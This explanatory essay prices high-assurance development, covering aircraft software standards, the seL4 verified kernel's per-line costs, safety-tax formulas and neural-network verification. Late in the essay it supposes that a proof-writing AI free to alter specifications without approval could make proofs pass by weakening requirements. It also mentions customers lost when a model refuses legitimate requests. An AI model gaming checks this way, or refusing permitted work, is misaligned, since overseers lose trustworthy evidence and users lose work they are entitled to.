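# What high-assurance AI development costs and who pays for safety work

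## What high assurance means and what counts as its cost

High-assurance development means building a system so that its makers can show, with strong evidence that outsiders can check, that it meets its critical requirements. Engineers have practised it for decades in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. People who buy a system, regulate it or live near it have reason to ask what it costs to establish that the system is safe, and who pays. The answer depends heavily on how much evidence is considered enough.

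### The evidence

NIST, the US standards agency, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim about a system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, uses "high assurance" only for systems that are functionally correct and have appropriate safety and security properties. Neither definition specifies how strong the grounds for confidence must be, and much of the cost depends on that.

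Take the software that manages fuel on an airliner. Its requirements describe an effect in the world: the engines never run short and the aircraft stays balanced. Its specification describes how the system will achieve that effect, down to which pump moves fuel from which tank. Its assumptions describe everything outside the software, such as the pumps and the crew. The computer scientist Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, breaks assurance into four claims about these documents:

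1. The requirements capture what the customer wants.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification satisfies the requirements, if the assumptions hold.
4. The finished system satisfies the specification, if the assumptions hold.

People have to find out what a customer wants through interviews, review and argument, because no calculation can establish it. Software can partly check whether code meets its specification, since both are texts.

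The most familiar evidence is testing, in which engineers run the system on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. That may be enough for modest reliability, but testing for extreme reliability would take too long. Under US guidance for airliners, a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. The guidance includes a figure of one in a billion per flight-hour as an aid to judgment. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) shows how such a number can be derived. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, there are a hundred failure conditions, so keeping the total to one failure in ten million hours means limiting each condition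 to one per billion hours. A single test rig would need about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours, and a thousand rigs would still need more than a century.

The US National Academies conclude that testing alone will rarely suffice for high levels of dependability and that developers must add analysis. The strongest form of analysis is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification. A proof covers every case in the specification, including those no tester thought of, but it doesn't show that the specification is right. According to Rushby, essentially all flight-software failures in the incident reports available in 2011 came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. This evidence is thin, because aircraft companies keep their internal data private and outsiders learn of a flaw only when it causes an incident.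 It still matters for a budget, because money spent on proving code doesn't protect against mistakes about what the code should do.

Analysis and testing can also replace each other to some extent, at different prices. Rushby writes the chance that a system fails when someone calls on it as a product:

P(failure) = P(the system has a fault) × P(failure, if it has a fault)

On his account, early nuclear regulators seem to have presumed that a protection system was faulty. That sets the first factor to 1, so testers had to show a failure rate below one in a thousand. If the regulators had accepted evidence of careful development as grounds for 90 percent confidence that the system had no fault, the first factor would have dropped to 0.1. The tests would then have needed to show only a failure rate below one in a hundred, which takes roughly a tenth as many runs. This saves money only if the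 evidence of careful development costs less than the test runs it replaces.

An assurance level is a grade in a certification standard that sets how much evidence a developer must produce. The grade rises with the harm a failure could do, so regulators do not ask for the most expensive evidence everywhere. DO-178C, the standard for civil aircraft software, has five levels. The counts below come from Rushby, except for Level E, which comes from the documentation of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof.

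| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need a check by people independent of the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The table counts objectives, not hours of work, so it doesn't show what each grade costs. Much of what grade A adds to grade B is independent checking, since A has only two more objectives but requires an independent check on twelve more.

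High assurance does not always require formal verification, so a cost figure for one can't be used for the other. Under Common Criteria, the international standard for security products, formal methods are compulsory only from the sixth of seven levels, and even the seventh allows an informal link between the design and the code, as the seL4 documentation points out. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, recommends formal verification at its two highest levels but does not require it.

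A standard sets the same list of requirements for every developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use, and the developer has more freedom to choose the evidence. Rushby thinks safety cases could cost less and give stronger assurance, since a generic standard may require unnecessary work on some parts of a system and too little scrutiny of others. But developers can also use that freedom to deceive themselves. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless. Safety cases therefore need sceptical readers, and the cost of assurance should include their time.

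Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, have adopted safety cases more readily than numerical targets. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the safety frameworks these companies publish commonly call for a safety case or an analysis of the remaining risk once safeguards are in place, but typically set no explicit quantitative threshold of the kind found in aviation and nuclear power. Without a threshold, nobody can say when the evidence is sufficient. This makes the cost of assurance harder to estimate for AI than for aircraft, because there is no obvious point at which to stop counting.

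### Four kinds of cost

A developer pays for assurance at different times and for different things. One-off costs go into tools and methods, such as a proof checker or a monitoring technique, that can serve many systems. Per-system costs go into evidence about a single product: its proofs, its safety case, and its evaluations, which for an AI model are systematic assessments of what it can do and how it behaves. Recurring costs continue for as long as the system is in use. They include monitoring, re-certification after changes, and repeated third-party audits, in which an organisation independent of the developer examines its safety practices. The cost of delay is the revenue, market position and research progress that a developer gives up when it trains or releases a model later. For one system, the sum is:

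C = F/n + S + R·t + D

Here C is the total cost of assuring the system, F is the one-off cost, and n is the number of systems that share it. S is the per-system cost, R is the recurring cost per year, t is the number of years in service, and D is the cost of delay.

In an invented example, three systems share an F of $30 million, S is $5 million, R is $2 million a year for five years, and D is $8 million. C is then 10 + 5 + 10 + 8, or $33 million for each system. If thirty systems share the tools, C falls to $24 million. Even if the tools were free, C would be $23 million.

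The terms also affect one another. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he was at OpenAI around the time of ChatGPT's release, gives an example. The company's first pipeline for training GPT-3 to follow instructions took about nine months. A later model needed only about three because the code and data already existed, so money spent on F had reduced D. The essay also gives a reason to be careful with n. At some point more capable models will need different techniques, and if a method stops working after two generations of models, its cost can be spread over only those two.

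Sharing reduces S less than one might hope. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer reuse evidence about some software, such as an operating system, from one certification to the next. But it certifies only complete aircraft and engines because, as Rushby explains, many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between parts that looked separate. Reusing evidence about a component therefore lowers the cost of certifying the next aircraft, but doesn't remove the need to examine the whole aircraft.

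In Rushby's statistical account of why aircraft certification works, R is part of the evidence, not aftercare. Flight tests before certification might provide a thousand trouble-free flights, while the fleet may go on to make a hundred million or more. The early evidence can't justify confidence in all those flights on the first day, but it can support confidence in, say, six months of operation by a small fleet. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six. This works only if someone keeps monitoring the fleet, reports every incident and repairs the faults that appear, all of which costs money for as long as the aircraft fly.

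Unlike the other terms, D never appears on an invoice. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If a rival picks up those customers, society loses less than the company does. If no one else offers the product, users also lose its benefits, and a D calculated from the developer's accounts is too low. Anyone estimating the cost of delay should therefore specify whose loss they are measuring.

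C is a gross figure. Arguments about AI more often concern a net figure, the safety tax, which is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in making a system safe, compared with an otherwise similar unsafe one. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, treats "safety tax" and "alignment tax" as synonyms. The difference between gross and net is large because developers test their products whether or not anyone worries about catastrophe. The National Academies' *Adopt a Strategic Approach to Software Assurance* (2010) put assurance at 30 to 50 percent of total cost for most software projects, including work on reliability and ordinary quality as well as security. The safety tax excludes any of that spending the unsafe version would also have needed.

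The formula has no separate term for lost performance, but *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* offers a way to price it. If a safer model does worse at some task, one can measure the loss as the extra computing power the model needs at the moment of use to catch up. A model that must produce two answers every time and keep the better one needs twice the computing power, a tax of 100 percent. This cost recurs with every use, so it belongs in R. Some losses can't easily be converted this way, such as the revenue lost when a customer leaves because the model refuses a legitimate request, and these have to go into R directly.

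The tax can also be negative. Human raters, on average, preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the model to do what people ask made it a better product, and customers will pay for that. But the result is limited evidence that safety is cheap, because the comparison left out content restrictions, other safeguards and the cost of proving any safety claim to a sceptic.

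Safety work means research, testing, safeguards, monitoring and security meant to reduce harm from AI. Capability work means research and training meant to make AI systems able to do more. Instruction training, such as InstructGPT's, fits both definitions, so a company can record its cost under either. The same ambiguity affects R&D compute, the computing power a company uses for research and training rather than for serving customers. Any published figure for the safety share of a budget therefore needs a list of what it includes.

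### Who writes the cheque and who bears the cost

The organisation that pays for safety work may not be the one that ultimately bears the cost. Only data can show who does, and it may be someone nobody thought to count. Economists make the same distinction with taxes. American employers send their share of the payroll tax to the government, but *Who Pays the Employer Share of the Payroll Tax?*, by Quinby, Wettstein and colleagues, notes that analysts typically assume workers bear it through lower wages, though the true division is unclear. *Payroll Tax Incidence* (2024), a US Census Bureau working paper, followed employers that faced unexpected increases in unemployment insurance tax. It found minimal evidence that wages fell but a significant drop in hiring, so part of the burden fell on people who did not get a job.

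Even the first payment for aircraft certification can take different forms. According to Rushby, in 2011 European agencies charged manufacturers a fee for their services, while the FAA charged nothing and left much of the oversight to engineers it approved but the manufacturers employed. Manufacturers paid in both cases, through fees in Europe and salaries in the United States. We can't tell from either arrangement how much of that money manufacturers recovered through aircraft prices, or how much airlines then recovered through ticket prices.

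Six groups can bear the cost of AI safety work or of leaving it undone. A developer bears the cost when safety work leaves it with less money for other things. Its investors bear it through lower returns or by covering larger losses. Customers bear the share that the company recovers through higher prices, called the pass-through. Taxpayers bear the cost when a government funds research or runs the tests, and donors bear it when a charity does. People who are harmed because a developer left safety work undone also bear a cost.

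An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's development cost does not include. A developer that looks only at its own accounts will therefore tend to spend too little on preventing such harm.

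Safety work, such as a published proof or testing method, can be a public good, which others can use without paying for it or using it up. Markets tend to produce too little of it because each company gains by waiting for another to pay. In the formula, the first funder pays all of F and later users pay none of it. Anyone can use the seL4 proofs for free, and DARPA publicly released the high-assurance software tools from HACMS, its programme to protect vehicles and other networked machines from hacking. American taxpayers paid for that programme, and a manufacturer in any country can now adopt the tools, though it still has to pay its own S, R and D.

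## The cost of building conventional software to high assurance

The makers of seL4, the operating-system kernel with a formal proof, recorded how much work each part of it took, which few software projects do. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only a minimal set of mechanisms, such as memory protection and message passing, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the first full proof in July 2009.

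### What the seL4 proof covers

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel in three layers. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of formal logic, sets out what the kernel must do in response to every request from a program, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into logic to produce this layer. The third layer is the C code, which does the same job at full speed. The team proved that the executable specification behaves only in ways the abstract specification allows, and that the C code behaves only in ways the executable specification allows. Every possible behaviour of the C code therefore agrees with the abstract specification.

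The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which a person supplies the argument and the computer checks each step. The proof came to 200,000 lines, including libraries. Much of the labour went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. One invariant might state that each backward link in a two-way list points to the right neighbour. Such a statement is easy to write down, but the team had to show that no operation in the kernel could break any of the more than 150 invariants.

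If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel will never crash, enter an infinite loop or be compromised by a buffer overflow, a common way of breaking into software. In 2009 those assumptions included the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware itself. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The team later spent about two person-years checking that the machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust the hardware. The proof also doesn't cover timing, so it can't rule out attacks that infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

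Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof found another 144. None of the 144 involved a flawed algorithm, because the earlier proof of the design had removed those. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but these could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### What it cost per line

Klein (2014) gives the fullest account of the effort, which totalled 22.7 person-years, nine-tenths of it for verification. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, the specifications 0.5, the proof of the design 8, the proof of the C code 3, and general tools and libraries 9. In the previous section's cost formula, the 9 person-years on tools and libraries belong to F, the one-off cost, and the other 13.7 to S, the cost of evidence and development for this one system.

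A total of about 25 person-years also appears in many places. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that it includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. Toby Murray (2015), a NICTA researcher, recommended the 2014 account as the authoritative one. The team members think they could repeat the work on a similar kernel in 8 person-years, while *Proof Statistics* more cautiously gives "less than 10". Both forecasts are for a team that already has the tools and experience, and a new team should expect to need more person-years.

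The published prices per line differ by more than these totals do.

| Account | What it includes | Person-years | Price per line | Price of 8,700 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein (2014) | Kernel, correctness proof, one-off tools | 22.7 | $362 | $3.1 million |
| Klein (2014), estimate for a repeat | A new kernel and its proof, with tools in place | 8 | $127 | $1.1 million |
| Klein, *From a Verified Kernel* | Whole project, with tools and abandoned models | 25 | About $700 | $6.1 million |
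| Klein, *From a Verified Kernel* | Work on the kernel's verification alone | 12 | Under $350 | Under $3.1 million |
| Rule of thumb for Common Criteria level 6 | Design, implementation and certification | Not given | $1,000 | $8.7 million |

Most of the gap between $362 and $700 per line comes from the price of labour, not the cost of tools, which both figures include. Multiplying $362 by 8,700 lines and dividing by 22.7 person-years gives about $139,000 per person-year. The same calculation with $700 and 25 person-years gives about $244,000. If Klein divided by only the 7,500 verified lines, the second rate falls to $210,000, still about 50% higher than the first. Anyone using either price should substitute their own labour rate, and current salaries will probably raise the result.

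On his blog, microkerneldude, seL4 co-designer Gernot Heiser puts the cost at under $400 a line, "not counting one-off investments into tools and proof libraries" (*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, 2016). But the 2014 paper he relies on does count those investments. Excluding the 9 person-years spent on tools, that paper's figures give about $218 a line.

None of these prices covers all the proofs and checks seL4 now has. The team later spent another $78 a line proving that the kernel enforces security properties, such as keeping one program from reading another's data without permission. With the security proofs, the machine-code check, a proof about system configuration and the proof of a faster message path, the total is about 31 person-years, or roughly $500 a line at the 2014 rate.

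The cost of seL4 is usually compared with the cost of certification under Common Criteria. At $400 a line, seL4's 8,700 lines cost about $3.5 million, while the rule of thumb for Common Criteria's sixth level, $1,000 a line, gives $8.7 million. seL4 also has stronger evidence, because its proof extends to the code. However, *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) describes the $1,000 as the cost of designing, implementing and certifying a system, and seL4's total includes no certification. Klein calls the comparison "not entirely fair" because Common Criteria mostly concerns security properties and verification is only one part of certification, though he considers it the most expensive part.

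The $1,000 figure is also weak. Heiser reports it as an estimate by Green Hills, a company that sells a high-assurance kernel, from about ten years before his post. The 2009 paper printed the rule of thumb ten times too high, a typing error the team later corrected, so claims of a far larger saving may come from that misprint. The sources on the other side have interests too, since Potts and colleagues work for General Dynamics, which sells secure systems, and for NICTA. It seems safe to conclude that a proof can compete on price with traditional high-assurance development for a small kernel, but the size of the saving is much less certain.

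### Compared with ordinary code

Pistachio, a microkernel from the same family as seL4, was built without formal proofs. Its skilled team in Karlsruhe, which had experience from an earlier kernel, took about 6 person-years. Heiser puts Pistachio's cost at a half to a third of seL4's. That fits seL4's 13.7 person-years without tools, which is 2.3 times Pistachio's total, but including the 9 person-years spent on tools raises the ratio to nearly four. He adds that Pistachio's team experimented less with the design and that its total excludes later debugging. The seL4 total doesn't include later maintenance of the proofs.

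The seL4 researchers give two multiples for the cost of verified code over ordinary code. The 2014 paper concludes that verified code costs about twice as much, but *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) cites that same paper for a factor of about five. Both start from an estimate made with SLOCCount, a standard tool, that a kernel of this size would take about 4 person-years without assurance. The factor of two is a forecast, based on the 8 person-years the team expects a repeat to take. The factor of five is closer to what happened, since the team actually spent 22.7 person-years, between five and six times the estimate.

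A third possible baseline is the 2.2 person-years the team itself needed to design and write the kernel. The finished project took ten times that effort. This multiple probably overstates the burden of verification, because the Haskell prototype that made the proof possible also seems to have made the kernel easier to write. Still, it shows that a "safety tax" on software depends heavily on what the unsafe version would have cost, which nobody observes directly.

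Verification also limited the kernel's speed. In the 2014 measurements, the verified path for passing a message took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to proving the faster version, but further speed gains were getting smaller relative to the cost of redoing the proof. The kernel's longest delay in responding to a signal from a device was about ten times what seemed achievable. Shortening it would have meant letting the kernel pause partway through more operations, and each new pause would have required invariants that were hard and expensive to prove. Many products can tolerate this delay, but some systems with strict timing requirements can't.

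### Keeping the proof up to date

A proof applies to one version of the code. After every change, seL4's developers run the whole proof through the checker, which identifies the parts that no longer hold and must be repaired. The 2014 paper reports several cases of such repairs but gives no general figure for the work.

| Change to seL4 | Effort to build | Effort to prove again |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
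| A new call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| A redesign of the scheduler, which decides what runs next | Not given | 9 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, single-use permissions to answer a message | Not given | About 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities touched less than 5 percent of the code but took 17 percent as much effort to verify as the original proof. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under restrictions, and many invariants relied on that. The new feature created and deleted them on the fly. Some conditions the proof needed turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and re-prove them for the whole kernel. An estimate based on the number of lines changed would have been far too low.

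At the 2014 labour rate, one such change a year adds about $139,000 to R, the recurring cost. Developers can limit this cost by choosing changes that fit the existing design and by leaving experimental features unproved until they are worth proving, but both choices slow the product's improvement. A correct proof also removes one common kind of maintenance, because it leaves no implementation bugs to fix in the verified code. A kernel that changes little will therefore gain more from a proof than an application whose owner wants new features every week.

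### Pricing a million lines

Proof effort doesn't grow in proportion to the code, so an estimated cost of $362 million for a million lines, at $362 each, is almost certainly wrong.

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* brings together three studies of how the parts of the seL4 project relate. Specification length grew roughly in proportion to code length, and the work a proof took grew in proportion to its length, but the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved. The last finding comes from *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), which measured individual lemmas, the intermediate results from which a large proof is built. The sample was 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

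Put together, the three relations suggest

E = E₀ × (L/L₀)²

where E is the effort to prove a program of L lines, and E₀ is the known effort for a program of L₀ lines. For seL4, E₀ is 11 person-years and L₀ is 8,700. A million lines is 115 times as large, and 115 squared is about 13,200. The formula then gives about 145,000 person-years, or $20 billion at the 2014 labour rate, for the proof alone.

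Invariants plausibly explain the square, because each operation has to preserve each invariant. A program with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 checks, and one with 20 of each needs 400. Many of these checks are trivial and a computer can do them, but the number of possible interactions still grows much faster than the program.

The $20 billion isn't a forecast either. The researchers measured the square relation on lemmas, not whole programs, and they caution that the three studies did not measure exactly the same things. The multiplier on the square varied widely between projects. The fit was also much weaker until they discounted definitions that appeared in a statement but were not used in its proof. When others examined the whole archive, the relation held well for only about 50 of some 200 entries, although software proofs were prominent among those 50.

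The cost also depends heavily on the program's structure. If engineers could divide the million lines into 115 parts, each the size of seL4, and prove each part without looking inside the others, the parts would take 11 person-years each. That comes to about 1,265 person-years, or some $175 million, plus the work of proving that the parts fit together. Microkernels are unusually hard to divide this way because their parts depend on one another so closely, and Klein expects ordinary applications to be better suited to it. Even so, when he wrote about the kernel project, he judged full correctness proofs infeasible for systems of millions of lines. The estimates of $175 million and $20 billion use the same labour rate and measured effort, and differ only in how well the program can be divided into parts that can be proved separately. Engineers have to find this out before they can quote a price.

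Projects of different sizes can't be ranked by price per line of code. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) objects to ranking projects by proof length per line of code, because a ratio is informative only when one quantity grows in proportion to the other. Small programs will tend to look cheap to verify regardless of the method used.

### Proving only the critical part

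Engineers can avoid most of the problem by designing a large system so that only a small part needs to be trusted. Klein's example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks, one secret and the other top secret, and must never let information pass between them. It runs several copies of Linux, each about a million lines long, and the designers assume that this code may be hostile. Besides the kernel, which keeps the copies separate, they have to trust only a manager program of about 2,000 lines, which erases and restarts the copy that makes the connection whenever the user switches networks.

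At $362 a line, verifying the manager would cost about $0.7 million. The kernel's proof already exists, and nobody has to prove how Linux behaves. The designers do need to show, at further cost, that their architecture confines Linux. Klein presented the complete argument as a plan with steps still to finish.

Boeing and its partners tried the idea on a full-size autonomous helicopter under DARPA's HACMS programme. In 2013, a team of hired attackers had taken over the original version and could have crashed it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how engineers first moved the existing software of the mission computer, which handles navigation and communication with the ground, onto seL4. They then split the software into isolated parts and rewrote the most critical ones in a safer programming language, but left the camera software unchanged. In a flight test in February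 2017, attackers given full control of the camera's part of the system could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. Boeing's engineers, rather than specialists in proof, did most of the work.

The system's developers say this approach costs less than traditional testing, but it covers only properties that isolation can enforce. Isolation can stop a camera program from sending commands to the motors, but it cannot stop the flight software from choosing a bad course. The savings shrink if safety depends on the behaviour of many large components. The same limit applies to computers that run AI models, because a proved kernel can confine a neural network, but the proof does not show whether the network's answers are good.

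### How aviation raises the price by level

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, relies mainly on documents, reviews and tests for high assurance. Its cost rises unevenly from level to level. The step from Level D to Level C more than doubles the number of objectives, so a manufacturer pays mostly for additional kinds of evidence. The step from C to B adds few objectives but many independent checks, so the manufacturer pays largely for a second group of people to examine kinds of evidence it already had to produce.

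Producing the evidence takes a lot of work. At the higher levels, the developer has to show that requirements are accurate, consistent and verifiable, and that each can be traced to the requirements above it. The software's architecture needs similar evidence. At Level A, the tests must also reach the highest degree of code coverage, which measures how much of the program's decision-making they exercise. Klein and colleagues point out that even complete coverage can miss a fault. If the kernel writes wrong data into the tables that control memory, every path through the code may look correct in the tests.

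Tools add to the cost, since a faulty tool could insert an error or hide one. A companion standard, DO-330, grades tools by what they do and by the level of the software. A tool that generates code for a Level A system has to meet the strictest grade, while one that only automates a check needs the lightest, which doesn't require evidence about the tool's own source code. Another supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal proofs as evidence. But according to seL4's documentation, its makers don't know of anyone who has yet qualified Isabelle/HOL for a DO-178C certification. Although the seL4 proofs are free, the first manufacturer to rely on them in an airliner might have to pay to qualify Isabelle/HOL.

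Potts and colleagues complain that certification schemes have been slow to drop tests that a proof has made redundant, so a manufacturer may pay for both the proof and the tests.

Nobody can calculate costs from the number of objectives alone, because one objective may apply to a few requirements or to thousands, and a careful manufacturer would have done some of the work anyway. Finding the cost difference between levels for a real product requires records of the hours spent on it.

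### Could verified code become as cheap as ordinary code?

Heiser argued in 2016 that the cost of building high-assurance software could fall within a few years. He noted that people had written almost all of seL4's proof by hand. Programmers would have less to prove if they used a language that rules out whole classes of error, and less to write by hand if a compiler generated a proof along with the code.

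His group built such a language, called Cogent. Its compiler turns a program into C and also produces a formal description of the program and a proof that the C matches it. People then only need to prove that the description satisfies the specification. Heiser estimated that this would have saved between a third and a half of seL4's verification effort. The same saving would reduce the 6 person-years of proof that the team expects for a new kernel to between 3 and 4. Adding 2.2 for writing the kernel brings the total to 5 to 6 person-years, which is about the effort Pistachio took but more than the 4 that SLOCCount predicts for ordinary development.

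The group tested Cogent on file systems, the software that organises data on a disk or memory chip. It verified two functions of one file system, with 300 and 200 lines of Cogent, at 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser warned against reading too much into this, because the functions were small and effort grows roughly with the square of size. File systems also divide into parts more easily than kernels do. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the saving came from Cogent. The code Cogent produced used about twice as much processor time as hand-written C, and programmers still had to write some data structures in C and verify them by hand. A year later, Klein and colleagues still called verification expensive and hard to scale.

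AI systems that write proofs would reduce a larger expense. In the seL4 accounts, the two main proofs took 11 person-years. If AI had written them at no cost, with the general tools already in place, the kernel and its specifications would have taken 2.7 person-years, or about $43 a line, which is less than either Pistachio or the SLOCCount estimate. Automation would need to remove only part of the proof effort to match those two figures. Starting from the estimate for repeating the project, it would have to remove a little over a third to match Pistachio and about 70 percent to match SLOCCount.

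Writing proofs suits an unreliable machine, because the checker rejects any wrong argument. A failed attempt wastes computing time but doesn't make the software less safe. If each attempt costs a dollars and the checker accepts a share p of them, an accepted proof costs a/p on average. With invented figures of 50 cents an attempt and a 5 percent success rate, that is $10. A high success rate can still make the savings look larger than they are, because the lemmas the machine fails to prove are likely to be the ones that take people longest. If it proves 90 percent of the lemmas, but the rest account for half of the human effort, the labour bill falls by only half.

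The $43 is also a floor because people need to approve changes to the specification. Proving seL4's design led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of them related to bugs. Each time a proof fails, someone has to decide whether the code is wrong, the specification is wrong or the argument needs another step. The team credited much of its speed to being able to discuss such changes with the kernel's designers. A machine that can alter the specification without approval might make the proof succeed by weakening what the specification requires.

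People also have to write the specification and check that it describes what they want. The abstract specification for seL4 took only about four person-months, but it was written by experts and described a small program with a stable purpose. The checker can't detect a missing requirement, and nearly all the flight-software failures in Rushby's review stemmed from requirements. Proving further properties of the specification helps to find such gaps. While working to prove that seL4 keeps information confidential, the team found ways information could leak that surprised even people who had worked on the kernel for years. That proof took about 41 person-months, about ten times the effort of writing the abstract specification.

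## The cost of verifying AI systems

Experts could write down how seL4 must respond to every request because programmers had decided all of it. The developers of a large AI model don't decide its behavior in this way. They choose an architecture and training data, and training then sets millions or billions of parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. An engineer can read every parameter without learning why the model gives one answer and not another. The code that runs the model is comparatively short, so a price per line of code is almost useless for estimating the cost of verifying the model.

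AI systems also lack a complete specification to verify them against. Engineers can state precisely that one program must never read another's memory, but they have no complete formal version of "do no harm". Whether an answer about medicine does harm depends on who reads it, what they already believe and what they do next. To prove anything about harm, someone would have to describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics and show that the description is accurate enough. A proof about a chatbot's effects would need assumptions about people, much as the seL4 proof had to assume that the hardware works.

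### What neural-network verifiers prove

Researchers can prove narrower claims about trained networks. A neural-network verifier starts with a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output should have. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim to be proved as

for all x in X: ψ(f(x))

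where f is the network, X is the set of inputs and ψ is the property. In practice the verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. It finishes with a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer.

The most widely studied property is local robustness. For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign is locally robust at that photograph if it gives the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than a small amount. A proof of local robustness covers all of these images, but it doesn't cover a different photograph or a stop sign half hidden by a branch.

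Verifiers calculate with ranges instead of checking images one by one. In an example adapted from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Suppose the label is correct whenever the score 3.5 + y₁ + y₂ is above zero. Each y lies between −2 and 2, so adding the ranges puts the score between −0.5 and 7.5, and the verifier can't rule out a wrong label. But the x₂ terms cancel, so the score always lies between 1.5 and 5.5 and the label is always correct. Adding the ranges gives too wide a result because it treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated.

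More precise methods keep track of such relationships, which takes more computing and memory. The verifier can also split the problem by handling negative and positive values of x₂ separately. Simple ranges then put the score between 0.5 and 6.5 in both halves, which proves the label correct, but the proof takes two calculations instead of one.

### How the computation grows

Many networks are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If the verifier can't determine which a unit will do, it may have to examine both cases. With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about a thousand for 10 units and a billion for 30. Good bounds eliminate most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow.

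Memory also limits what can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with one very wide layer, whose parameters took up about 4 gigabytes, and the calculation needed nearly 27. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory on each. In deeper networks, though, the same technique made the bounds much looser, so the verifier could prove less. A second technique left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by only 34 to 39 percent.

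*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and a main track of 24 problem sets, up from 16 sets in the previous year's contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The best tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limits for the whole track add up to 132 hours, so running one tool up to every limit would cost only about $330 if a suitable machine rents for $2.50 an hour (an assumed price).

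| Network in the 2026 competition | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two small vision transformers | Labelling small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators with a built-in checker | Drawing a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 | Labelling photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

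The largest network was VGG16, with 138 million parameters and a problem set from 2022. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. They are challenges for the verification tools, so 138 million parameters shouldn't be taken as the size of a network that someone has proved robust. Parameter counts can also mislead for the image generators, which are large but have only five inputs that can vary, leaving far less to check.

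The vision transformers are more relevant to today's AI, since language models use the transformer architecture. The competition's versions have two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify, and they label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Gemma 3 1B, a small language model by current standards, has about 13,000 times as many parameters as these vision transformers.

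Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then performs worse. Ladner and colleagues give results for one network design trained to withstand two sizes of change to an image. With the smaller change, the network labelled 83.5 percent of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 percent. With a change four times as large, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent. The lost accuracy is part of the safety tax. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks had produced no answer after 1,000 seconds each, a total of more than 800 hours of computing.

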